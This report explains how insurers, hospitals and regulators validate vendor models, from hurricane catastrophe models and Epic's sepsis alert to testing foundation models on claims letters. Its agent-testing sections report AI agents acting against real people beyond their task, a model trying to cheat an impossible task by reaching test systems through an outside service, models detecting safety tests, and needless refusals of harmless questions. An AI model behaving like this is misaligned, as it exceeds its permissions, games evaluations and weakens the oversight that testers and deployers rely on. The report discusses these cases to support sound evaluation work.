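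It therefore turns to losses for the whole industry, but these also need adjusting. Hurricane Katrina cost insurers $41.1 billion in 2005. By a common rule, the cost of a repeat doubles every ten years as people build more and prices rise, which would put it at about $62 billion in 2011. The imaginary insurer thinks that growth rate is too high for a decade in which construction slowed. A model that estimates the cost of a repeat at $50 billion would look 20% too low if the rule is right, but 22% too high if costs have not grown at all.

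### Adjustments, gaps and sign-off

The clearest adjustment in the example is to how school buildings are classified. RMS advised its clients to classify every building on a school site as a school, but the imaginary insurer classifies each building by its use, so a sports hall counts as an entertainment venue and an administrative block as an office.

| Schools' share of the direct commercial book | 1-in-200 loss | Average annual loss |
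|---|---|---|
| Old version | 18% | 14% |
| Version 11, following RMS's advice | 23% | 18% |
| Version 11, each building classified separately | 19% | 15% |

If losses on other buildings stay the same, this reduces the schools' part of the 1-in-200 loss by about 21% and the whole book's by 5%. The insurer justifies the change on the grounds that the new results are closer to its own claims data. But if RMS fitted its damage curve to claims from entire school sites, the curve already averages sturdy and fragile buildings, and moving only the sturdy ones to milder curves would make the total too low.

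The insurer tests and adjusts the vendor's output in this way to form its own view of risk, a documented judgement that can differ from the vendor's. The document also lists what the model leaves out, such as floods from rain far inland, the cost of handling claims, and a factory's lost income when a storm closes its supplier. If any of these omissions is material, the insurer must allow for it elsewhere in its capital calculation.

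The validation team recommends using version 11 with RMS's near-term frequencies, even though its own research gave little support to the assumption about storms reaching land. The team prefers to be cautious while research continues, and it reserves the right to scale the frequencies later. A committee can then challenge the findings before it decides. This is reasonable because the committee knows which assumption is weak and which way the team chose to err. Choosing the lower estimate on equally weak evidence would have been harder to defend.

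### Reviewing the next version

A vendor's update can change the insurer's capital requirement, so Solvency II treats it as a possible change to the internal model. Under EIOPA's *Guidelines on the use of internal models*, each insurer should have a policy that defines major and minor changes. Major changes need the supervisor's approval, and the insurer reports minor ones at least quarterly.

The insurer must also consider whether several minor changes amount to a major one, normally by comparing the current model with the last version its supervisor approved. Suppose the policy treats any 10% change in required capital as major, and four successive updates each lower required capital by 4%. No single update is major, but together they lower it by 15%.

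The guidelines also call for an insurer to justify any delay in changing the model after finding that it needs a change. This addresses the habit, described by Liberty Mutual Reinsurance in 2011, of adopting lower loss estimates immediately but higher ones only after a year or two. According to EIOPA, an insurer must change its internal model as soon as possible if validation shows that the model no longer meets the legal tests.

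### What an insurer can test without the source code

The imaginary insurer did all this without seeing RMS's code. It could change the inputs and settings, watch the results and compare them with outside evidence. But for some parts of a catastrophe model, such tests leave a good deal to trust:

| Part of the model | What the insurer can check | What it mostly takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Storm frequencies | Simulated landfalls against public records | The frequency of storms too rare to appear in the records |
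| Wind | Modelled winds against measurements from past storms | The vendor's computer simulations where measurements are scarce |
| Damage | The effect of changing one feature of a building, and its own claims | Other insurers' claims, which the vendor used to fit the damage curves |
| Policy terms | A sample of policies, calculated by hand | Very little |
| Software | Whether repeated runs agree and match the vendor's published examples | Whether the code does what the documents describe |

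Outside review can reduce how much users have to trust the vendor. RMS had published some of its research in scientific journals and hired a meteorologist from Florida State University to review its storm and wind calculations. This helps less with the software than with the science, and software can have errors, as AIR's version 12 did in 2010.

In practice, "detailed understanding" in the law must mean that the insurer can explain the model's main assumptions, show how they affect its own results and identify where the evidence is limited, rather than that it could rebuild the model.

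### The industry's guide and the role of brokers

British insurers had to work out much of this before Solvency II applied. In December 2011 the Association of British Insurers published an advisory guide, *Industry Good Practice for Catastrophe Modelling*, which practitioners wrote after workshops with the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator. *Catastrophe models and solvency II* summarises the guide from the perspective of EQECAT, a model vendor where the paper's author, Chávez-López, worked.

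The guide required directors to know a model's strengths and weaknesses, though not to understand every component. The specialists who ran the model had to record why they chose it and each of its settings, so that the insurer would keep that knowledge if they left. They also had to validate any adjustments they made to the model. An insurer could use one vendor's model or several, as long as it applied its method consistently.

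Under the guide, an insurer with no modelling staff could have its broker run the model and interpret the results, or hire a company just to clean up its property data. It would need a written agreement about who did what, and often a confidentiality agreement with the vendor. But the insurer remained responsible for understanding the model and for the main decisions about its use.

Brokers can do some of this work better than a small insurer, because they see results from many clients and can use one study of a model's science for all of them. *Evaluation of Cyber Models* (2022), by Gallagher, a broker that assesses models of cyberattack losses, stresses that evaluating a model is different from validating it. A broker can evaluate how good a model is in general, but validation also depends on the insurer's own policies and claims. Brokers also earn money by arranging reinsurance, so an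 insurer should be careful about relying on its broker's view of how much reinsurance it needs.

### The American professional standard

The United States put a similar duty on individual actuaries. Actuarial Standard of Practice 38, which the profession's Actuarial Standards Board adopted in 2000 and revised in 2021, applies to actuaries whose work relies on catastrophe models, for example in a request to raise premiums. The actuary may rely on meteorologists and engineers for matters outside her expertise, but she must still have a basic understanding of the model, judge whether it suits the task and satisfy herself that someone has validated it appropriately.

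| | Solvency II | Actuarial Standard 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The insurer and its board | The individual actuary |
| When the duty applies | When the model is part of an approved internal model | When the actuary's professional work relies on the model |
| Understanding required | Detailed | Basic |
| Main check | The supervisor's approval before use | Professional discipline, usually after a complaint |

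The American standard costs less to follow and covers small insurers that have no internal model, as long as an actuary does the work. But an actuary who finds a serious fault may have little power over how the company uses the model. Solvency II gives validators more influence because a supervisor can refuse to approve the internal model, which would force the insurer to calculate its capital another way.

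### Whether the duty worked

The duty to validate under Solvency II applies to few insurers. Of 2,458 companies in 2020, 91 used a partial internal model and 56 a full one, according to Grochola and Schluetter (2023). Together they made up 6% of the companies, though they were generally larger. The other 94% used the standard formula, so they could use a vendor's model to set prices or buy reinsurance without having to pass the six tests.

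Lloyd's reviewed its syndicates' validation reports in 2019, examining 43 in detail. The reports covered whole capital models, of which catastrophe models are only one part. Lloyd's *Internal Model Validation* (2019) lists the most common critical failings, which syndicates had to fix immediately or face a higher capital requirement. Failings in the reverse stress test ranked first. In this test, directors imagine a loss that would ruin the business, estimate how likely it is and compare their estimate with the model's. Failings in testing the model against experience ranked fifth.

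In Lloyd's example, the directors imagine losing £300 million through a hurricane and a rise in the cost of old liability claims, and they estimate the chance at 1 in 100 years. They will accept a model estimate between 1 in 75 and 1 in 125. The closest simulated years have chances of 1 in 131 and 1 in 152, so the model fails. It passes when the validator checks the hurricane loss and the liability losses separately, which suggests that it may understate the chance of several losses happening together. Validators can run this test without the source code. But the directors' estimate is only a guess, so a failure justifies investigating the model but doesn't prove it is faulty.

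Lloyd's also found that reports were not clear enough about what happened after a test failed. This is a serious weakness, because finding a fault achieves little if nobody acts on it. However, syndicates had improved their profit and loss attribution and their testing of reinsurance since the previous year.

These reviews measure how well insurers complied, not whether their loss estimates became more accurate. Large hurricanes are too rare to settle that quickly, and comparing insurers could mislead because those that validate carefully probably differ from others in many ways. The documents make a better test possible. If a hurricane hits the schools in Lloyd's example, the insurer can rerun the storm with RMS's classification and with its own, then see which result is closer to its claims. An insurer that adjusted the model without keeping records could not make this comparison.

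### Paperwork and small firms

At its 2019 workshop, Lloyd's acknowledged on a slide that many insurers regarded validation as "a box ticking exercise". It had already tried to reduce the burden by letting syndicates examine different parts of their capital models in depth over a three-year cycle, but syndicates complained that they now validated everything annually and did extra work every third year. Lloyd's replied that it wanted smarter validation, not less, and that insurers could concentrate on their material risks and on whatever had changed. It also asked whether a test that always passes is worth running.

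The complaint persists. *Internal model validation*, by the consultancy Barnett Waddingham, describes a discussion in which practitioners generally agreed that the process had changed little under Solvency II. In a survey for the *Market Insights Report* (2025) by LCP, another consultancy, 63% of firms named reporting as one of the most demanding parts of validation. Deadlines were a struggle for 59%, and staffing for the same share. One respondent wanted to "look at fewer things in more depth". LCP sells validation services and software to automate them, so it benefits if firms find the work difficult, but its findings match what Lloyd's heard six years earlier.

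Validation is supposed to be done by people who did not build the model, yet 63% of the surveyed firms used their capital team, which normally runs the internal model. This matters less for a catastrophe model, since the vendor built it, but if the capital team chose the vendor and made the adjustments, it is still checking its own decisions. About 43% of firms paid an outside company to do some or all of their validation.

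Most firms (69%) told LCP that the regulators' expectations were clear and reasonable. Those that did not agree were typically smaller and had fewer staff. Lloyd's principle of matching the work to the risk is a better answer for these firms than excusing them because of their size, since one hurricane can ruin a small insurer as easily as a large one. A small insurer that depends on one coastal state should examine its hurricane model closely, with a broker's help if necessary, but could spend very little time on a model of European windstorms.

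Regulators have started to cut the requirements. Britain has dropped profit and loss attribution. In LCP's survey, 37% of firms found it demanding, although Lloyd's had listed it among the most valuable tests in 2019. According to LCP, Lloyd's also planned to pilot partial internal models in 2026 and may let syndicates use them to set capital for 2028. Syndicates would then model their largest insurance risks in detail and use simpler methods for the rest, which should give their validators more time for the hurricane model.

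## How a deployer can test a foundation model it did not build

Solvency II requires some insurers to validate the models they buy. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction tool before anyone independent of its vendor had published a test of it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early.

Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of about half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is far simpler than a foundation model. It uses a formula to turn entries in a patient's record into a risk score, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. But the hospitals were in the same position as firms that deploy AI. Another company had built the model using data from other hospitals' patients, and each hospital had to decide whether to trust it with its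 own patients.

### A sepsis alarm at one hospital

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert, which was within the range that Epic suggested. The study's totals give this table:

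| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of stays, so picking the same number of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already given antibiotics in time to most of the patients it caught. The model identified 183 patients who had not received them in time, one for every 38 alerts.

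Wong, Otles and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient with sepsis has a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's internal documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short* in Fierce Healthcare.

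### Why the vendor's figures were higher

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reported that Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that a model developed this way learns to recognise sepsis when doctors do. Epic's figures were right for its own definition, but hospitals needed warnings about patients whose sepsis doctors had not yet noticed.

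A later analysis of 77,000 adults at the same health system, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), shows how much the timing matters:

| Scores included in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| From the whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its scores probably rose because doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital that tested it on complete records would have found it excellent, although it was almost useless as an early warning.

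Epic replied that the 2021 analysis ignored the tuning that should come before use, and that Michigan's low threshold suited a team that wanted to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUC. Epic also denied that the formula was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see it. If administrators could see it, the formula alone still would not show how well the model worked on their own hospital's patients.

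Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

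### The second version at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had made this adjustment. The new version outperformed the old one at all four.

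| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of scored cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

These health systems could not safely have copied each other's thresholds. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

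The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers their scores unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases (60% of the remaining 70%). A hospital that relied on the AUC alone would not have known this.

An editorial that accompanied the 2021 study warned that hospitals might be unable to test more complex models locally, Fierce Healthcare reported. The new version is more complex than the old one, but the four health systems could still test it because they needed only its scores and their patients' outcomes. A deployer can test a foundation model with a narrow task in the same way.

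### How many hospitals test the tools they use

In a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, 61% of those that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy and 44% had tested them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally. Building a model and testing one take similar skills, so the hospitals most dependent on vendors were often the least able to check the vendors' products.

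The next survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), found that 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. Another 11% had tested some or a few, and 15% did not know. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital could have answered yes after a flawed test, such as one that ran the sepsis model on complete records.

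In 74% of the hospitals, several groups shared responsibility for evaluation. Chang and colleagues compare this to finance, where risk managers and internal auditors check the work of front-line staff. But involving more groups helps only if at least one of them runs a sound test.

Hospitals have adopted generative AI much faster than they adopted predictive tools. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, and that 85% of the hospitals using it had models from third parties other than their records vendor. *Validation and Trust* (UPMC Enterprises, 2026), which reports on a small survey of health-system leaders, describes significant gaps in validation and testing environments.

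### Defining the use and the harm

An insurer that wants a foundation model to sort its claims letters should start by writing down exactly what the model may do. For example, the model might sort home insurance letters into urgent and ordinary, with a clerk reading the urgent ones the same day. A missed urgent letter could leave a family under a leaking roof for two weeks, while a false alarm takes a clerk a few minutes, so the insurer should measure the two errors separately. If 5% of letters are urgent, a model that labels every letter ordinary is 95% accurate but misses every urgent one.

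The insurer also needs to know how well its clerks do the job now. A model that misses 3% of urgent letters is an improvement if clerks miss 6%, but not if they miss 1%. The insurer should decide what miss rate it will accept before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a limit the model has already met.

### Building a private test set

The test letters should come from the insurer's own files and contain only what a clerk had on the day each letter arrived. Using a scan that shows a "priority" stamp added later by a clerk would repeat the mistake of scoring the sepsis model after doctors had acted.

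The insurer should also keep the letters private, so that no future model learns the answers in training. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of tasks that most people find easy, withholds 432 of its 544 questions to stop models from being tuned to the test. Staff who write the insurer's prompt will adjust it until it handles the letters they are given, so they need a different set of letters from the one used in the test.

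Writing a reliable answer key takes careful work. People working alone correctly answered 80.3% of Kelly and colleagues' draft questions, and reviewers later discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key or similar faults. An insurer could have two experienced clerks label each letter independently, without seeing the model's answer, and ask a third to settle disagreements. If the clerks often disagree, the insurer needs a clearer definition of "urgent" before it can test any model.

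A random sample of letters will show how the system performs overall, but it may contain very few urgent or handwritten ones. The insurer can add more of these and report their results separately.

### How many letters are enough

Suppose the model handles *n* letters without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and failures are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

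(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Under this "rule of three", the failure rate is probably below 3/*n* if there are no failures in *n* cases. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
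|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 | about 95 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,500 |

Only cases in which the failure could occur count toward the test. To show that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent letters, the insurer needs 3,000 urgent letters. If 5% of its letters are urgent, it would have to go through 60,000 letters to find them. A small insurer may have to settle for testing the model on 300 urgent letters and showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

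Ten runs or ten rewordings of one letter count as fewer than ten independent cases because their results are correlated. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of related cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between their results. For the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within groups of four similar questions. At 0.20, an insurer that wrote four versions of each of 750 letters would have the equivalent of about 1,875 independent letters (3,000 / 1.6). If the test found no failures, the insurer could rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 625.

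The calculation is also valid only if future letters resemble the test letters. After a hurricane, the insurer may receive thousands of letters of a kind that was rare in its sample.

### Grading answers with another AI model

When the model only sorts letters, a simple program can compare its answers with the key. If the insurer also wants summaries or draft replies, many answers may be acceptable, and someone has to judge them. Human grading is slow, so testers often use another AI model as the grader and give it written instructions on what counts as correct.

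Kelly and colleagues used a Google model to grade 58,752 answers, then had an Anthropic model re-examine the ones that failed. It flagged 3% of those as possibly correct. This is reassuring, but because the check covered only failed answers, it could not find bad answers that the grader had passed, which matter more to an insurer.

AI graders may also disagree on matters of judgement. When two of them examined the same 1,492 failures, they assigned the same main cause to 84% of them. But one grader marked the model as having expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 19% of the failures, and the other did so in 13%.

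The insurer should therefore have people regrade a random sample, including answers that the AI grader passed. If the grader fails a share *a* of the good answers and passes a share *b* of the bad ones, then

true failure rate = (observed failure rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the grader fails 4% of the summaries, and the human check shows that it fails 1% of good summaries and passes 40% of bad ones. The true failure rate is then 0.03 / 0.59, or about 5.1%. Because the grader catches only 60% of bad summaries, finding no confirmed failures in 3,000 summaries rules out a failure rate above 1 in 600. With a grader that caught every bad summary, the same result would rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

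### Repeating questions and changing the wording

A model that answers a question correctly once may fail when someone repeats or rephrases it. *Humanity's First Exam* measures this with 136 groups of four similar questions, such as counting objects in a picture or following a formatting rule. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times, then calculated single-try accuracy and the chance of 16 correct answers in a row, four for each question in a group.

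| Model | One answer right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did better because its errors were mostly on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. With four attempts at each question, its chance of at least one right answer was 97.9%, hardly more than with one. An insurer could not catch errors like these by running each letter twice and comparing the answers. Across the models, though, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

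An insurer should expect fewer failures on routine work than Kelly and colleagues found, because they selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The insurer will usually run each letter only once, so single-try accuracy on its own letters remains the most important figure.

Testing different wordings is still worthwhile for fairness. Two customers with the same damage should not wait different lengths of time because one writes in short sentences. The insurer can take 100 letters, change the names, spelling and order without changing the facts, and count how often the model's answer changes.

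The exam also shows why an insurer should test with the inputs and settings it will use. Errors in reading images caused 73% of wrong answers, so photographs and scanned handwriting need their own tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of getting all 16 answers right fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when it used less reasoning effort. An insurer that tests at a high setting and then switches to a lower one to save money will not know its real error rate. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless, so the insurer should count refusals as failures too.

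### Testing the whole system

The answers customers receive depend on the whole system, including the search program and the staff who review the output. Suppose the model answers questions about cover correctly 97% of the time when it has the right policy wording, and the search program finds that wording 95% of the time. If the wrong wording always leads to a wrong answer, the system fails about 8% of the time (1 − 0.97 × 0.95), compared with 3% for the model when it has the right wording. If reviewers catch half of the errors, customers still receive wrong answers about 4% of the time.

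The insurer can mix known errors into its reviewers' work and measure how many they catch. People who see many false alarms may stop paying attention, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Even with the new sepsis model, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

Before launch, the insurer could run a silent trial, in which the system sorts live letters for a few weeks while clerks work without seeing its answers. The trial would show which urgent letters only the system caught and which only the clerks caught. Such a trial is much harder to run after launch, when clerks can see the system's answers and their decisions are no longer an independent check on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have tested both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

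### Setting limits and monitoring

The deployer should use the test results to set written limits on use. For example, an insurer that uses a model to sort mail might let it sort typed letters but have clerks sort handwritten ones, and stop automatic sorting if the miss rate goes above 3%. Insurers keep similar records of what their catastrophe models leave out.

After launch, someone should regularly check the letters that the system classed as ordinary, because these include the urgent ones it missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 letters, the model missed 5 of the 50 urgent ones and left 860 letters unflagged. If a clerk reads a random 100 unflagged letters each week, she will find on average about 2.3 missed ones in four weeks. If the miss rate triples, she will find about 6.9, which would be unlikely if the rate had not changed. She should judge each letter without knowing how the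 system classed it. When the vendor changes the model, the insurer can also run a paired test of the two versions.

### Open-ended tasks and agents

This procedure works best for a narrow task. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on healthcare AI, argues that even general-purpose models need tests for each specific setting, because patients, data and views of what counts as a benefit differ. This could take a lot of work. Hospitals with AI reported an average of 9.4 uses from a list of 16, according to Richwine and colleagues, so a typical hospital would need about nine test sets. If staff can ask a general assistant anything, the deployer can't test every request, but it can test the most common ones, forbid the most dangerous ones and review a sample of the rest.

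Agents are harder to test because they act as well as answer. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has an 82% chance of finishing without an error, assuming the errors are independent. An agent can also do damage during the test. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

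An insurer that wants an AI agent to pay claims should test it on a copy of the payment system that cannot move money. But the copy may lack the old records and unusual cases that cause trouble in the real system, so the insurer should begin live use with small payments that a person must approve.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Good conduct in a test is harder to interpret if the model recognised the test, although recognition does not prove that the model changed its behaviour. Deployers also cannot assume good conduct, because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, according to AISI's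 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions, than for tests of letter sorting. Unlike outside testers who have to invent scenarios, the insurer can also use real letters in exactly the format its live system sends, which gives the model few clues that it is in a test.

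The weekly checks add some protection. If the system missed 3% of urgent letters before launch but misses 8% in use, the letters may have changed, the vendor may have changed the model, or the model may have behaved differently in the test. The insurer should act on the higher figure while it looks for the cause.

### What testers gain from deeper access

Tests of a model's answers can show that it fails without showing why. The Michigan researchers could explain the sepsis model's misleading accuracy because they could compare the time of every score with the time of doctors' orders. Gao and colleagues could detect altered versions of Meta's Llama models because Meta had published the weights.

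When testing an agent, the record of what the model did before its final answer is especially useful. AISI gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a setup error. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's test systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. A tester who saw only the final answer would probably have recorded an ordinary failure.

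Testers increasingly use another AI model to read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). But Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the limits of many monitoring techniques are also poorly understood. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may have missed some.

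A deployer can record its own agent's actions without the vendor's permission, and it should do so from the first test. A deployer usually cannot get the model's weights or test the model before the vendor releases it, so it has to rely on outside testers with better access for evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

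## Regulators and outside experts who examine the vendor directly

A state can have one team of experts examine a hurricane model for all the insurers that use it. The team can ask to see things that no vendor would show to hundreds of customers, such as its source code. Florida has done this since the 1990s. In the first 12 years, its reviewers examined eight models, made 52 visits to vendors and spent just over $4 million, or about $77,000 a visit. If 100 insurers had each paid that much to inspect one model, they would have spent $7.7 million, and most of them would have learned the same things.

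### How Florida reviews a hurricane model

After Hurricane Andrew, insurers asked Florida for large premium increases and supported them with models that the state's regulators had little means of judging. In 1995 the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel that decides which models are reliable enough for setting home insurance premiums. The law behind it, *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, recognises a need for expert evaluation of computer models. The Commission is administratively part of the State Board of Administration, which manages the state's investments, but it must exercise its powers independently, according to its *Report of Activities* (2011).

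The Commission publishes standards for a model's weather science, statistics, damage estimates, actuarial calculations and software. The vendor files a long document explaining how its model meets each one, including results that every vendor must report in the same form. A site team then spends several days at the vendor's office, where its actuary, computer scientist, meteorologist, statistician and structural engineer read the code and question the people who wrote it. The Commission then votes in a public meeting and accepts a model only if it meets every standard.

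A vendor would hesitate to show its damage curves at a public meeting, since competitors could attend. A 2005 bill in the Florida Legislature proposed to keep trade secrets out of the public records and to close the parts of meetings where the Commission discusses them. The current law, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* in the Florida Statutes (2025), contains both exemptions. Legislators have had to revisit the records exemption several times. The Florida Legislature's *HB 7119* (2010) tied it to the definition in the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which should stop vendors from deciding for themselves what counts as a secret. The Florida Senate's *OGSR/Hurricane or Flood Loss Models* (2019) analyses a bill to save the exemption from repeal.

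Approval is temporary because vendors must show that their models meet the Commission's new standards each time it revises them. *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Publishes Hurricane Standards Report* (Colodny Fass, 2017) notes that the Commission has revised its standards every two years since 2009, and did so every year before that. The Commission can also act between reviews, as it did in 2010 when it suspended AIR's version 12 for two weeks over a software error.

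An insurer asking to raise home insurance premiums in Florida may not adjust the output of an approved model, though it may average the results of several. This is almost the opposite of Solvency II, which expects insurers to question and correct a vendor's numbers. Florida's rule prevents insurers from making only the adjustments that raise a model's output, but it also prevents an insurer that has found a real fault in the model from correcting for it in that request.

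The system depends on finding enough experts. In November 2025 the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology was missing four of its 12 members, according to its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). It lacked a meteorologist, a statistician, an insurance finance expert and its actuary from the insurance industry. The site team has a meteorologist and a statistician, but without its own, the Commission is less able to challenge what the site team reports.

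### RMS's near-term hurricane rates

Hurricane models normally assumed that storms would strike at their average rate over the past century or so. In 2006, after two very destructive seasons, the vendor RMS switched its model's standard setting to a forecast for the next five years. It had consulted four hurricane scientists, who expected more storms than usual. The change raised modelled average annual losses by about 40% in Florida, the Gulf states and the South-East, and by 25% to 30% further north. The other two main vendors also released near-term versions.

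In later rounds, RMS gave its scientists a list of statistical models and asked how much weight each deserved. The forecast was then a weighted average:

forecast = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here *fᵢ* is the number of storms that model *i* predicts, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to one. If every model on the list predicts between 0.7 and 0.9 major hurricanes a year, the scientists cannot produce a forecast of 0.6, however they assign the weights. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies disaster losses, found that random weights gave nearly the same forecast as the experts' weights. The list, which RMS had drawn up, therefore affected the forecast more than the scientists' opinions of the models did. A reviewer who checked only that the scientists were eminent would have missed RMS's influence on the forecast.

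Florida's standards tied storm frequencies to the historical record, so insurers could not use the forecast to set premiums there. The Commission held a workshop in January 2009 that covered near-term models, Colodny Fass reported. But reinsurers and rating agencies did not need the Commission's approval to use the forecast, and insurers pass the cost of reinsurance on to their customers. Paige St. John of the *Sarasota Herald-Tribune* reported in 2010 that RMS's change had in effect opened an $82 billion gap between the money insurers had and what they needed.

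Only four hurricanes struck the United States from 2006 to 2010, and none was major (Category 3 or above). Karen Clark's consultancy compared the forecasts with the outcome and found that all three vendors had overestimated insured losses. The table compares the major hurricanes that struck the mainland with the long-run average of about 0.6 a year and with a rate one third higher, which is within the range of RMS's forecasts.

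| Period | Major hurricanes | Expected at the long-run rate | Expected at a rate one third higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2011–2016 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 2017–2025 | 10 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| All 20 years | 10 | 12.0 | 16.0 |

If storms strike independently, the chance of none in a period is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. Five years without a major hurricane had a 5.0% chance at the long-run rate and a 1.8% chance at the higher one. The quiet spell was thus 2.7 times as likely at the long-run rate, which is evidence against the forecast but far from proof. All 20 years together favour the long-run rate by only about three to one. (RMS revised its forecasts along the way, so this is a test of a lasting increase and not of each version.)

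Twelve hurricanes formed in the Atlantic in 2010, so the season was not especially quiet, but none reached the United States at hurricane strength. The forecast went wrong mainly by overestimating the share of storms that reach land. The imaginary insurer in Lloyd's example tested the assumption about that share and could not confirm it.

The Commission could not have known in 2006 how the next five years would turn out. It relied on a rule that favours long records, which kept a poorly supported increase out of one part of homeowners' premiums. If a warmer climate did bring more storms ashore, the same rule would exclude a correct forecast until decades of losses had confirmed it.

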